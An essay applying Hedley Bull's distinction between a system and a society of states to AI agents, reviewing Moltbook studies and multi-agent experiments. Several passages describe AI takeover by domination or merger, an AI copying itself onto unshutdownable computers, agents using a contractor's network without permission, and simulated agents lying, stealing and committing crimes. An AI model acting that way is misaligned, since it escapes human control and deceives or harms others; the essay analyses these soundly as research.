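# System or society among AI agents, and whether humans would be members

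## What separates a society from a mere system

In the study of international relations, a system of states is a group of states whose actions affect one another enough that each has to take the others into account. The members of a society of states also consider themselves bound by common rules and take part in common institutions, such as diplomacy and law. The best-known version of this distinction is in *The Concept of Order in World Politics*, the opening chapter of Hedley Bull's book *The Anarchical Society* (1977). The distinction helps to explain how powers such as Persia and the Ottoman Empire could fight, trade and negotiate with a society of states for generations without belonging to it.

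The distinction also applies to AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents increasingly exchange messages, compete for computing time and check each other's output. These interactions make them a system at most. If agents also came to hold one another to rules and treat a breach as a wrong, they would have the beginnings of a society, and it would then matter a great deal whom the rules protected. Humans might be members with claims of their own or outsiders whom the members spare when it suits them, or the rules might take no account of humans at all.

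### Bull's definitions

Bull belonged to the English School, a loose group of scholars who wanted to explain why relations among states are fairly orderly without a government over them. According to Suganami's *The English School in a Nutshell* (2010), Bull began with the Oxford English Dictionary, which explained "anarchy" as absence of rule but also as disorder and confusion. He asked whether the absence of a ruler brings disorder when the parties are states, and concluded that it need not. States are more self-sufficient than individuals and much less vulnerable to physical threats, so they can survive reasonably well without the protection that a government gives its citizens. Western states had also developed rules and institutions that kept a tolerable degree of order among them.

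Bull defines a system of states as two or more states with enough contact, and enough effect on one another's decisions, to behave in some measure "as parts of a whole". Each becomes "a necessary element in the calculations of the other". The peoples of the Americas before Columbus formed no system with the states of Europe, because neither side considered the other's conduct in its plans. Contact does not have to be friendly or direct. Bolivia and Nepal have little to do with each other, but they are linked through a chain of other states, and Bull counted that as enough.

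A society exists when a group of states, aware of certain common interests and values, "conceive themselves to be bound by a common set of rules" and "share in the working of common institutions". Bull's collaborator Adam Watson, in *Hedley Bull, states systems and international societies* (1987), called this the definitive formulation. When Bull went on to describe the states of his own day, he wrote more cautiously that they recognised common interests and perhaps some common values. Shared values therefore look more like a help than a requirement. Without them, the two definitions yield five tests for any group of actors:

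1. Are there two or more independent powers, meaning actors that can act on their own account and affect what other such actors decide?
2. Does each have to reckon with the others when it decides what to do?
3. Are they aware of interests that they have in common?
4. Do they hold themselves bound by common rules?
5. Do they share in institutions that uphold those rules?

Independence and mutual impact are enough for a system. A society has to pass all five.

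Nothing in the list mentions territory or human beings. Bull wrote about states, which have a government, a territory and a population, but he knew that history has many independent communities that lacked one or another of these. He remarked that a wider theory of the relations of powers could include them, with the relations of states as a special case. His remark allows the idea to be applied to AI, provided that an AI system can count as a power. Suganami's account of sovereignty gives some guidance on whether it can. C. A. W. Manning and Alan James, two other members of the English School, held that a state remains sovereign however many legal obligations it takes on, so long as it does not become part of another state. By the same reasoning, an AI agent could obey many rules and still be a separate power. It would be harder to count an agent as a power if it is only a working part of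 a company or of a larger AI system.

The test of binding rules probably carries the most weight, and it is easy to conclude too quickly that a group meets it. Suppose two states each keep their patrols on their own bank of a river. If each does so because it expects the other to do the same and neither wants a clash, they are following a convention. If one patrol crosses and the other state merely changes its plans, they had only a convention. But if the injured state protests and thinks itself entitled to an apology, and the offender feels a need to offer an excuse, they have a binding rule, one whose breach they treat as a wrong that justifies complaint or punishment. Alan James, in *System or Society?* (1993), notes that Bull regarded rules as binding by their nature. Mutual caution, however regular, would therefore not have satisfied him.

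Buzan (2004) points out in *The primary institutions of international society* that Bull explicitly used "institutions" to mean settled practices rather than intergovernmental organisations. Bull's main examples were international law, diplomacy, the balance of power, the special role of the great powers, and war. Such practices last a long time and evolve more than they are designed. They also help define who the actors are, as the rules of chess define what a bishop is. Buzan compares them to an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a wall keeps people out physically but a line of markers keeps them out only if they accept it as a boundary. Money works the same way, since paper buys things only as long as people treat it as money.

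The forms institutions take vary a good deal between societies. Martin Wight, another early member of the School, found messengers, a diplomatic language and religious festivals among the institutions of premodern societies of states, and the classical Greek cities often used arbitration. So there is no reason to expect embassies among AI agents. A shared file in which agents list their tasks is only a tool, but if the agents made a practice of respecting one another's entries, and could appeal to that practice when an agent ignored it, they would be close to having an institution in Bull's sense.

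### Three goals that no society does without

Bull defined order by its purpose. Books in a row form a pattern, but someone looking for a particular volume wants them arranged by author or subject. Social order is likewise a pattern of conduct that sustains certain goals, and Bull identified three as elementary: that people have some security against violence that kills or injures them, that they keep their promises and agreements, and that possession is somewhat stable rather than open to constant and unlimited challenges.

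Part of the reason to expect these in every society is the meaning of the word. We would hardly call a group a society if nobody in it could expect any safety, any honouring of agreements or any security of possession. Bull added that a society's other aims presuppose some success with these three, and that all actual societies seem to provide for them. He did not claim that they outrank everything else. People sometimes break the peace for the sake of justice, and he allowed that they may be right to.

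The list rests on some ordinary facts about human beings. In his notes, Bull credits the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who had argued that any workable body of law must take account of a few "simple truisms". People can hurt one another. They are roughly equal in strength, a condition that David Hume had already tied to justice. Their concern for others is limited, as are their resources, foresight and self-control. Hart stressed that these facts could have been different. For example, creatures with shells too hard to pierce would have little use for a rule against killing.

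Some of the facts are different for AI systems. An agent that its operator can restore from a saved copy loses less through deletion than a person loses through death, so a rule against deletion might benefit agents less than the rule against killing benefits people. The nearest thing to violence among agents might be tampering with an agent's memory or instructions. The other two goals apply to agents more easily. Reliable agreements are useful to agents that divide up a job, as is stable possession when agents share computers, accounts or budgets.

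Bull also deliberately defined order without mentioning rules. He thought nearly every human society relies on rules to secure the elementary goals, but he treated rules as a means and held that order could in principle exist without them. If his definition had included rules, anyone who found order would have found rules by definition, and it would have made no sense to ask what was producing the order.

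Order without rules is easy to arrange among AI agents, though among people it is mostly a theoretical possibility. If a company runs a thousand agents and its scheduling software gives each one its own files and keeps the others out, the agents have stable possession even though none of them regards anything as binding. An observer who saw only how smoothly they worked together could easily take them for a society.

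### Envoys and agreements are not enough

Diplomatic contact can mislead in the same way. For centuries, European states exchanged envoys with states elsewhere and made agreements with them about trade, war and alliance. Bull denied that such dealings show a society by themselves. Cortés parleyed with the Aztec ruler, George III sent Lord Macartney to Peking, and Queen Victoria's representatives made agreements with Maori chiefs. Bull thought that the two sides in these cases did not see themselves as members of one society with similar rights and duties. They lacked a sense of common interest that could give the exchanges some prospect of lasting, shared rules for conducting them, and institutions that both sides had an interest in preserving.

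Messages and deals between AI agents, or between agents and people, are therefore weak evidence of a society. An agent may negotiate a price with a human customer and deliver what it agreed to without either supposing that the other belongs to a common body with common rights.

Bull thought that some systems fall between those that are clearly societies and those that clearly are not. In these cases, the sense of common interest is tentative, the rules are so vague that one may doubt whether they count as rules, or the institutions are only beginning to form. Many arrangements among AI agents probably belong in this middle group, since the agents have been interacting in large numbers for only a short time.

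### Does regular contact already make a society?

James attacked the distinction between system and society, which he said earlier critics of Bull's treatment of international society had left unchallenged. He argued that states cannot deal with one another regularly unless they already share rules that establish who may speak for whom, protect envoys, and define what counts as an agreement. But Bull held that only a society has such rules and the diplomacy that goes with them. If every set of states in regular contact has them, a mere system of states never occurs.

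*Lost in Translation?* (Weisdorf 2013) reports that Manning, like James, thought that only "international society" made sense, and that Watson came to question whether one could make sense of a system apart from a society. Andrew Linklater and Suganami later concluded that beyond the most elementary interaction "there really is no clear demarcation" between system and society.

One reply is to treat the difference between a system and a society as a matter of degree. Buzan took this view, as Nicholas Lees recounts in *International society is to international system as world society is to...?*. Buzan thought purely physical interaction between human groups was so rare that examples had to come from science fiction. He therefore proposed a spectrum of societies, from conflict-ridden to closely knit, with the pure system as a limiting case at one end.

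Lees thinks this concedes too much. He sees system and society as two aspects of the same order. The societal aspect is the rules and practices that the parties understand themselves to share. The systemic aspect is what their dealings bring about without anyone intending it, which happens even where there are many rules. For example, states that fully respect one another's rights can still drift into an arms race. The two aspects also require different evidence. An outside observer can trace unintended effects without consulting the participants, but an account of their society has to be one they would recognise.

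James seems to be right that no sharp line exists, and Bull partly concedes this with his own unclear cases. But the objection establishes less than it appears to, because a rule that protects a messenger does very little to limit what the sender and receiver may do to each other afterwards. Two powers could follow it scrupulously and still accept no limit on seizing each other's land.

Contact between AI agents is even weaker evidence of shared rules than contact between states. States had to work out for themselves how to communicate, whereas engineers write the message formats and login procedures that agents use, so agents can be in constant contact from the start without having agreed on anything. Lees's requirement that participants recognise their rules is also hard to check. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often appeal to rules, so an agent's statement that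 a rule binds it is poor evidence by itself. The agents' response when one of them breaks the rule is better evidence.

The distinction also matters for membership. If regular contact were enough to make a society, humans and AI agents would already share one, because they deal with each other every day. But humans still would not know whether they could claim anything under its rules. It seems better to ask Bull's five questions separately and to accept answers such as "partly" or "only among some of them".

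### Two routes from system to society

Buzan's earlier article *From International System to International Society* (1993) described two ways a society of states can arise. One starts from a shared culture. Peoples with a common language, religion or history already agree on some of what is fair or sacred, and their states can build on that. Wight thought a states-system would not form without some cultural unity among its members, and the Greek cities, with their common language and games, fit that view well.

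The other route starts from practical need. When powers cannot avoid one another and have no rules for dealing with each other, traders lose their goods and quarrels grow into wars that neither side wanted. So the powers work out rules, whatever they think of each other's religions, and over time those rules may become institutions. Buzan considers mutual recognition the decisive step, in which the powers accept one another as the same type of entity and on that basis grant each other equal legal standing.

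There is better historical evidence for societies starting from a shared culture than from practical need. Bull himself observed that past international societies had all rested to some extent on a common culture or civilisation. The best evidence for the practical route is that states such as Japan and Siam entered the European society of states without sharing its religion or history. But they joined an existing society, and did so under heavy pressure, so it is less certain whether need alone can found one.

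AI agents might form a society through shared culture or through practical need, and which of these they follow would affect the position of humans. Models trained on much the same human writing start with something like a common culture, which humans share. Practical need is a less dependable tie, because it would include humans while agents had to manage their contact with them, but perhaps not afterwards. Humans might also fail to meet Buzan's condition of recognition if agents granted standing only to their own type of entity.

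The questions about AI systems are whether they have a society or only a system and, if they have a society, who is in it.

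## Whether AI systems are separate powers that affect one another

AI agents do not clearly meet Bull's first two tests, which are whether there are independent powers and whether each has to reckon with the others. The agents already make many decisions that no person reviews, but they run on people's computers and under people's instructions. Huge numbers of them also exchange messages, though this does not always change what either side does.

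### Independence from owners and operators

Bull thought a state must be supreme over every other authority within its territory and population, and independent of any outside authority. It must claim this supremacy and independence and have them in practice. A government in exile may claim supremacy over its country, but it is not a state in Bull's sense while someone else controls the territory.

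The closest thing an AI system has to territory is its set of instances, meaning the running copies of a model, together with their memory, their instructions and the computers they run on. Outsiders currently control all of these. A developer trains the model and can withdraw it, a hosting company supplies the computers, and a user or business sets the tasks. A state that a neighbour could shut down would be independent only as long as the neighbour allowed it. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, notes that the main model behind a July 2026 incident, in which about 1,200 agents organised themselves over an improvised message board, is now deactivated and encrypted.

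Some agents look freer than this. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site where only AI agents may post and humans may watch. Its agents have founded a religion and written manifestos. But according to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so it works more like a "programmable persona" than an independent actor. Some owners give their agents wide discretion. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a settings file that grants an agent "FULL autonomy" on Moltbook and tells it not to wait for human input. Whoever wrote that line can delete it at any time, just as a capital can recall a colonial governor. Many of these agents also work for their owners as personal assistants and coding tools and use the site on the side, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as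 Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make the best case for treating AI systems as actors in their own right. They imagine an agent that someone has asked to plan a poetry reading. The agent chooses the venue, date and guest list itself. Its goals come from its training, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the situation it meets, and nobody fully controls or observes the mixture. They conclude that such an agent makes its own decisions in pursuit of its own goals.

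That seems right, but employees also make decisions that their employers never see, and they are not sovereign. Bull's test depends on who prevails when the agent and its owner disagree. To count as a power, an AI system would probably need secure control of enough computers and money to keep running against its owner's wishes, and the final say over its instructions and any further training. Arbel and colleagues emphasise the first requirement, because an AI cannot run without computing power.

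They also propose a legal form, the "A-corp", that would give AI systems some of this. An A-corp is a company that AIs would run and that could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Humans would still own it, so the AIs inside would have a separate legal existence but remain under an outside authority. An AI that copied itself onto computers that nobody could find or shut down would be independent in practice but have no accepted right to independence. If it could also defend those computers, governments and other AIs would have to take it into account whatever its legal status. That would be enough to make it part of a system of powers, though the others might never accept it as a member of a society.

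No AI system described in the studies below is close to either position. Today the powers are the firms, governments and individuals that direct the agents. It still matters how many separate actors the agents would be if they became independent, and whether they affect one another now.

### When a thousand copies are one actor

Counting states is mostly easy, because each has a territory and a government. AI systems are harder to count because they can copy, split and merge. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a household that asks its AI assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and deploy a cluster of small agents to examine nearby routers. One or more of these systems use a defence contractor's network without permission. The original assistant and its copies might be one actor or eighteen,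 and it is unclear whether the other company's model and the small agents belong with them.

The scholars count agents by their goals. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did, and the law can deter them only by treating them as one agent and punishing both.

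Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a similar criterion in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They count any amount of powerful machinery as a single AI if it "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows". Any number of instances that all work towards the same end are therefore parts of one AI.

By this criterion, a thousand instances of one model could be one actor or many. If a drug company sets them all to look for the same molecule, and each drops its own line of search when another finds a better one, they are one actor. If a thousand holidaymakers each send an instance to book the last cheap room in the same hotel, the instances compete, but on behalf of their users, and they might stop as soon as the users did. Calling them a thousand AI powers would be misleading. They would be closer to separate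 powers if each kept its own memory for years, held its own budget and guarded that budget against the rest. One practical sign that instances are a single actor is that they give up computing time to one another without expecting anything in return.

By the same criterion, two systems from rival companies would count as one power if they came to pursue a single end. Copies with identical training could come to pursue different ends as they gathered different memories, and they would then count as separate powers. So counting running programs or developers doesn't show how many powers there are, and the number may change over time.

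Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the question is more about words than substance. That may be true for some purposes, but a society needs at least two members. If all the agents in a well-ordered group are parts of one AI, the rules among them are like the office rules of a ministry, and the agents are like its departments rather than members of a society. Mistaking such a group for a society would matter to humans in particular, because a department cannot admit anyone to membership, and other departments cannot hold it to account for how it treats outsiders.

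Arbel and colleagues expect that A-corps would sort AIs into countable units without anyone having to inspect their goals. An AI that managed an A-corp would share control only with AIs that had the same goals, because others might seize the company's resources. Managers that shared control with the wrong AIs would lose their money and computing power, and their companies would fail. This prediction is based on incentives, and it relies on competition being strong enough to eliminate badly run companies. It suggests that property could help to draw boundaries between AI actors, as territory does between states.

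### How several powers could become one

Even if several independent AI systems existed, they might not stay separate. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two ways they could end up as one.

The first is domination, in which one AI makes a breakthrough, uses its head start to overcome every potential competitor and takes control of the world. It then has no other power to reckon with, so there is no system, let alone a society. It would be like an empire that had conquered every state within reach. The empire's subjects might live under laws, but the laws would be its own, and no other power could complain if it broke them.

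The second is merger, in which several AIs that want to avoid a damaging contest might build a single successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or find a way to fuse their minds directly. Merger begins with an agreement among powers but ends their separate existence, much as England and Scotland ceased to be sovereign states when they united in 1707. The terms of the agreement might survive in the successor's goals, but none of the original parties would be left to insist on them.

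Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine two AIs overseeing the construction of a third that both trust to represent their joint interests. The two would have merged if they handed it everything they controlled, but if they stayed separate and used it only to settle disputes, it would be something like a shared court, a case halfway between separation and merger.

An AI might defeat every other AI and still face human governments strong enough to resist it. There would then be a system in which only one of the powers was an AI. Under complete domination or a complete merger, however, people's safety would depend on the goals of the one remaining AI, because no other power would be left to deter it.

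Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict that one AI will win, and call the matter "a hard call". They conclude only that a plan for human safety is "not off to a good start" if it needs several AIs to go on dealing with one another. This seems fair, since anyone who hopes that a society of AIs will protect humans has to explain why there will still be several of them.

### Interaction without influence on Moltbook

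Bull's second test, mutual impact, is easier to study now because it does not require guessing what independent AI systems would do. Moltbook is the largest public source of evidence. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that prompts an agent at intervals to read the site and decide whether to post. Agents can post, comment, vote and set up topic-based communities called submolts.

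*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examines the site's activity from its launch to 8 February 2026. About 2.6 million agents had registered, but only 38,830 had written a post and 18,285 a comment. After removing posts repeated word for word more than a thousand times, the researchers counted about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments.

The researchers wanted to know whether taking part in the site changed the agents. They looked for effects seen in human communities, where members tend to pick up one another's topics and ways of talking, notice what earns approval, and come to agree on who is worth listening to.

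The researchers first compared the meaning of posts, using a language model to convert each post into a list of numbers and calculating how similar those lists were. The average post soon became almost the same from one day to the next, with a similarity close to 1, the maximum, but individual posts stayed about as different from one another as before. For each agent with at least ten posts, the researchers also compared the earlier half with the later half. Most agents had shifted only modestly, the most active ones least, and an agent was as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.

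Next came feedback. The researchers divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks, for example of ten, and picked out the 30% with the best scores and the 30% with the worst. They then calculated

net progress = (change in distance from the worst posts) − (change in distance from the best posts),

where each change runs from one block to the next. An agent that learned from votes would move away from its failures and towards its successes, so its net progress would be positive. The results clustered around zero, and they looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

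Commenting had no more effect than voting. When an agent commented on a post, the researchers compared about twenty of the agent's posts from before the comment with about twenty from after it. If commenting had influenced the agent, its later posts should have been closer in meaning to the post it commented on. On average they were not, and the results largely overlapped with those for randomly chosen posts that the agent had not commented on.

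Agents did not stay influential either. Li and colleagues ranked them each day with PageRank, which scores an agent highly when it attracts comments from others who themselves attract comments. The top agents' share of influence fell sharply after the first few days. Only a handful stood out on any day, and they changed from day to day. The researchers also posted 45 requests for agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, five received comments that named a user or post, and only one received valid references.

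Li and colleagues sum up the agents' behaviour as "interaction without influence". For Bull, a system requires both contact between the parties and that each figure in the other's calculations. Moltbook's agents had a great deal of contact, but most seem to have changed their behaviour little in response to what the others did. On this evidence, the site hardly meets even the test for a system.

The evidence has some limits. Similarity of meaning measures what agents talk about, so it would miss an agent that read a warning about a scam and changed its password without posting about it. The data also cover less than two weeks. Li and colleagues themselves saw thousands of posts in which agents began minting tokens, a kind of homemade cryptocurrency, which they took as a sign that agents can coordinate quickly when there is something to gain.

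### Studies that found norms and institutions

Other researchers reported much more social activity. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Yukun Jiang and colleagues, who reported complex institutions and conflicts within five days of the launch. Some agents proposed systems of government and economic arrangements. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes an archive covering several months, in which agents form communities, reinforce local norms and influence one another through repeated interaction. The archive covers a longer period than Li and colleagues studied, so influence may have grown with time. Running their before-and-after comparison on the later months would be a good way to test this.

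Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence of this kind in *MoltNet*, a month-long study of 148,000 agents. They sorted the posts in 189 of the larger communities into clusters and asked a language model whether each cluster showed a clear norm. In 130 of the communities, at least one cluster did. They also examined the response to a flood of posts about a token system called mbc-20, which made up 96% of everything on the site on 9 February. In communities unrelated to tokens, agents wrote 886 posts discussing the flood, 305 of them complaints.

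These complaints are probably the best sign of a society on Moltbook, because the agents making them objected to others' conduct and didn't just adjust to it. They also show that what some agents did affected others. But there were 305 complaints among more than a million posts, and a language model trained on many human complaints about spam can easily produce more. The evidence would be stronger if the token posters had offered excuses or stopped, or if other agents had shut them out. A recurring style of post is even weaker evidence, because agents with similar training and the same instructions would produce one without paying attention to each other.

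Feng and colleagues also found that agents posted more after a success, which appears to conflict with the finding that votes have no effect. The conflict may be small, because Li and colleagues asked whether votes changed what agents wrote about, while Feng and colleagues measured the share of an agent's posts that came after its most popular one. That share will be high for any agent whose most popular post came early, whether or not the votes encouraged it to post more. The same dataset shows little conversation. Only 2.9% of pairs who interacted commented on each other's posts, and 65.6% of posts received no comments.

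Patterns across the whole site can also mislead about whether agents take account of one another. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), analysed about 185,000 active agents and found several patterns also seen in human online communities, such as a few posts receiving most of the attention and interest in a post fading with time. But a site that shows everyone the same popular posts could produce these patterns even if no agent took account of another. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that the early activity looked less like sustained conversation than like many agents reacting in parallel. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reported that 47.3% of communities died within an hour. Agents could found an institution in five days, but it is unclear how many of them went on to use it.

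### How much of the activity was human

Another problem is that people may have been behind the most striking episodes. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site then claimed to have, and the news outlet 404 Media found that a flaw let humans post as any agent.

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish what agents posted on their own from what their owners prompted. OpenClaw typically wakes an agent every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person will prompt it at irregular times. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average, so a low figure means regular timing. By this measure, 15.3% of the agents looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced, with the rest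 in between. Li also traced six of Moltbook's most famous phenomena, including the religion and the manifestos against humanity, and found that none had clearly started with an autonomous agent.

An agent might post irregularly without human involvement, because its computer was unreliable or because it found more to respond to on some days. Ning Li also found no link between timing and other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language. But the method gained some support when the site shut down for 44 hours after the security breach and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing, as one would expect if those agents had the most attentive owners. Brach and colleagues also cite a finding that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, though agents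 have no reason of their own to keep those hours.

Comments were more automatic. Brach and colleagues found that the typical post that drew a comment got its first one within about 34 seconds, and Ning Li found that four accounts had produced 32% of all comments. So the site combined human prompting with automated replies, and neither is good evidence of independent agents taking account of one another. *Form Without Function* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. Strict limits in the agents' instructions changed their behaviour overnight, while softer guidance had little effect. The instructions therefore probably explain more of the agents' behaviour than anything they learned from each other.

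### When agents have something at stake

AI agents may still be able to form a system. On Moltbook, it makes almost no difference to an agent whether it attends to the others, and Simon suggests that the missing condition was a shared task with real consequences. The agents in the July 2026 incident shared a hard problem, and the investigators believe that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone.

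Agents that share a task can still fail at it. Simon cites Silo-Bench, a set of problems that agents can solve only by pooling information that each holds separately. Across more than 1,600 runs, agents talked a great deal but often failed to combine what they knew, and groups of fifty or more never solved the hardest problems. But agents can affect one another without being competent. If one agent's failure to pass on a fact can ruin another's work, each has reason to take the other into account, even if it does so badly. Agents that share tasks, computers or budgets can therefore meet the second of Bull's tests while still failing the first, and companies are giving them more and more work of that kind.

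## How AI agents come to share rules

Agents that share work or computers have reasons to develop regular ways of dealing with one another. These may become conventions, and conventions may become binding rules. There is good evidence that AI agents can form conventions, but much less that they hold one another to binding rules.

### Conventions and binding rules

Agents can behave alike without paying attention to each other. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) gives the example of animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the same water source. Each would drink there even if the others stayed away, whereas a convention depends on what each party expects the others to do.

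Suppose two agents each have to pick a name for the same object, Q or M, without consulting each other. Both gain 100 points if their names match and lose 50 if they don't. If an agent expects its partner to pick Q with probability p, its average score will be

for picking Q: 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

for picking M: 100(1 − p) − 50p = 100 − 150p

Q is the better choice whenever p is above one half. At p = 0.8, for example, an agent that chooses Q earns 70 points on average, while one that chooses M loses 20. Once most agents use Q, each does best by using it too, though M would have worked just as well if they had started with it. Nobody has to enforce the convention, because an agent that departs from it loses 50 points instead of gaining 100.

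Many of the rules a society needs are harder to keep, because an agent can gain by breaking them. Economists study this problem with the public goods game. In one example, four agents have 10 units each and can put any amount into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 16. If one agent keeps its 10 units while the others contribute all of theirs, it ends up with 22 and the others with 12. If all four keep their units, each ends up with 10. Expecting the others to contribute doesn't give an agent a reason to contribute as well.

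Punishment can provide a reason to contribute. If each of the other three spends 1 unit to take 3 from the free-rider, the free-rider ends up with 13, less than it would have earned by contributing. But punishing leaves each of the three with 11, 1 less than if it had not punished, so each would rather someone else did it. People often punish anyway, partly because free-riding makes them angry.

Punishment alone doesn't show that a rule is binding in Bull's sense. Anagnou and Salge describe a simulated market in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high and to respond to undercutting with temporary price wars. The price wars punished the undercutter, but the algorithms may have started them only because doing so was profitable. A complaint from a party with nothing to gain would be better evidence that a rule is binding.

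### The naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses a naming game with these payoffs to test whether AI agents would develop a convention without anyone arranging it. In the main experiments, each group had 24 agents running on the same language model and ten letters to choose from. The researchers repeatedly picked two agents at random and asked each for a letter. An agent could see the choices and results from its last five turns. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points, but did not tell it that it belonged to a group.

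At first, partners rarely matched. Then one letter became more common, and soon the whole group was using it. With three of the four models, groups agreed on a letter by about the fifteenth round, while those using Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents needed a similar number of rounds to agree.

Some letters won far more often than others, although each should have had the same chance. To find out why, the researchers ran a version with only two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory of earlier turns picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. But after two mismatches in a row, an agent whose latest partner had picked M went back to M 85% of the time, while an agent with the same history but the letters swapped went back to Q only 45% of the time. Such differences built up over many turns until the group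 favoured M, a bias that testing a single agent on its first turn would not have revealed.

The researchers also took groups that had already settled on a name and introduced agents that always used the other one. Once there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched. The share required ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. Llama 3.1 groups dropped the less favoured name even without these agents. An earlier experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

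Quadir, announcing the study for City St George's, University of London, wrote that groups of language models "can self-organise into societies". That goes too far by Bull's tests, because the agents did not know they were in a group and so could hardly be aware of interests they had in common with it. When some agents persistently used the wrong name, the others adjusted to them, much as a state might change its plans after a foreign patrol crosses the river. The agents might have objected if the game had let them do more than choose letters.

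Anagnou and Salge count the shared name in the naming game as a norm. They define a norm as a regular behaviour that agents maintain by affecting something the others act as if they care about, where similar groups could have settled on a different behaviour. The shared name qualifies because a mismatch makes the partner lose points and different groups choose different letters. Anagnou and Salge leave attitudes out of the definition so that it can cover animals and machines. This makes it useful for finding norms, but a group could meet it without anyone regarding a breach as wrong.

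### Beliefs about what others should do

In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) tried to measure such attitudes directly. Twelve agents played the public goods game in groups of four for twenty rounds, with the same payoffs as in the example above. After each round, every agent privately reported what contribution it considered typical and what contribution it considered socially acceptable.

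The agents came to agree on what contributions were typical and what were acceptable, but more closely on what was typical. When they could talk before contributing, the standard deviation of their beliefs about typical contributions fell from 0.85 units in the first three rounds to 0.10 in the last three, and for acceptable contributions it fell from 1.01 to 0.32. Agents that had given less than they thought acceptable tended to give more in the next round.

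This is some evidence that agents can hold a standard and act on it. However, merely asking the questions raised contributions in all four models, and agents saw their earlier answers when they made later decisions, so the researchers may have helped create the standard they were measuring. Agents also rated one another, and low contributors got poorer ratings, which made others less likely to choose them as partners. This did little to change the low contributors' behaviour, while discussion had a much larger effect.

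### Five simulated worlds

Agents had far more room to make and enforce rules in the simulations described in *EMERGENCE WORLD*, which the New York company Emergence AI published in May 2026. Five parallel worlds with ten agents each ran for 15 days. Agents had to earn energy to survive, and they could trade credits, send messages, steal, punch one another and set fire to buildings. They could also propose laws and sanctions at a town hall, where a proposal needed 70% approval. The worlds differed only in the models behind the agents.

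| Model behind the agents | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 237 or 352 | 15 |

The Grok world ended after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but failed to do what they needed to survive, and all died within a week. The company reports two crime figures for the mixed world, 352 in its web account and 237 in the by-agent breakdown in the accompanying paper (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026, *Emergence World*).

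The crime counts are weak evidence of whether the agents had rules of their own. Emergence AI wrote the bans on theft, violence, arson and deception, and repeated them in the agents' instructions and in the tool descriptions. An agent that never stole may just have been following its instructions. The laws that the agents passed are more interesting, but Akkil and colleagues did not measure whether agents obeyed them. In the Claude world, 98% of votes were in favour, and the company suspected that agents were approving proposals without scrutiny. That world also had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, agents begged for credits by claiming to have none left when the records showed that they still had some.

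In a few episodes, agents came closer to treating a rule as binding. In the mixed world, an agent that had received credits for its vote publicly rejected the deal and returned them. Another agent, Mira, was one of two that committed 91% of that world's crimes, and it later cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence", which doesn't sound like an admission of having wronged anyone, so it may not have been accepting punishment.

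The agents also seem to have copied one another. Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6% of their actions when they lived among themselves, but in only 0.4% in the mixed world. Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves and three in about 8,000 actions in the mixed world. Akkil said in Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. Such imitation can make a group's behaviour more uniform, but agents that regarded crime as wrong would be expected to condemn it, even if they also copied it.

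The company used cheaper models rather than each developer's best, reported figures from one representative run per world, and made no causal claims about the models. The role-play is probably a bigger problem, since a language model in a simulated town hall may propose an amendment or denounce an arsonist only because that usually happens next in such a setting.

### Punishing rule-breakers

Experiments on punishment have had mixed results. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared language model agents with people in a public goods game. When players could fine one another, people's contributions in the final round rose by about twelve tokens, while the agents' contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The agents tended to fine the wrong players, and some did so in the first round, when they could not have been retaliating for earlier fines.

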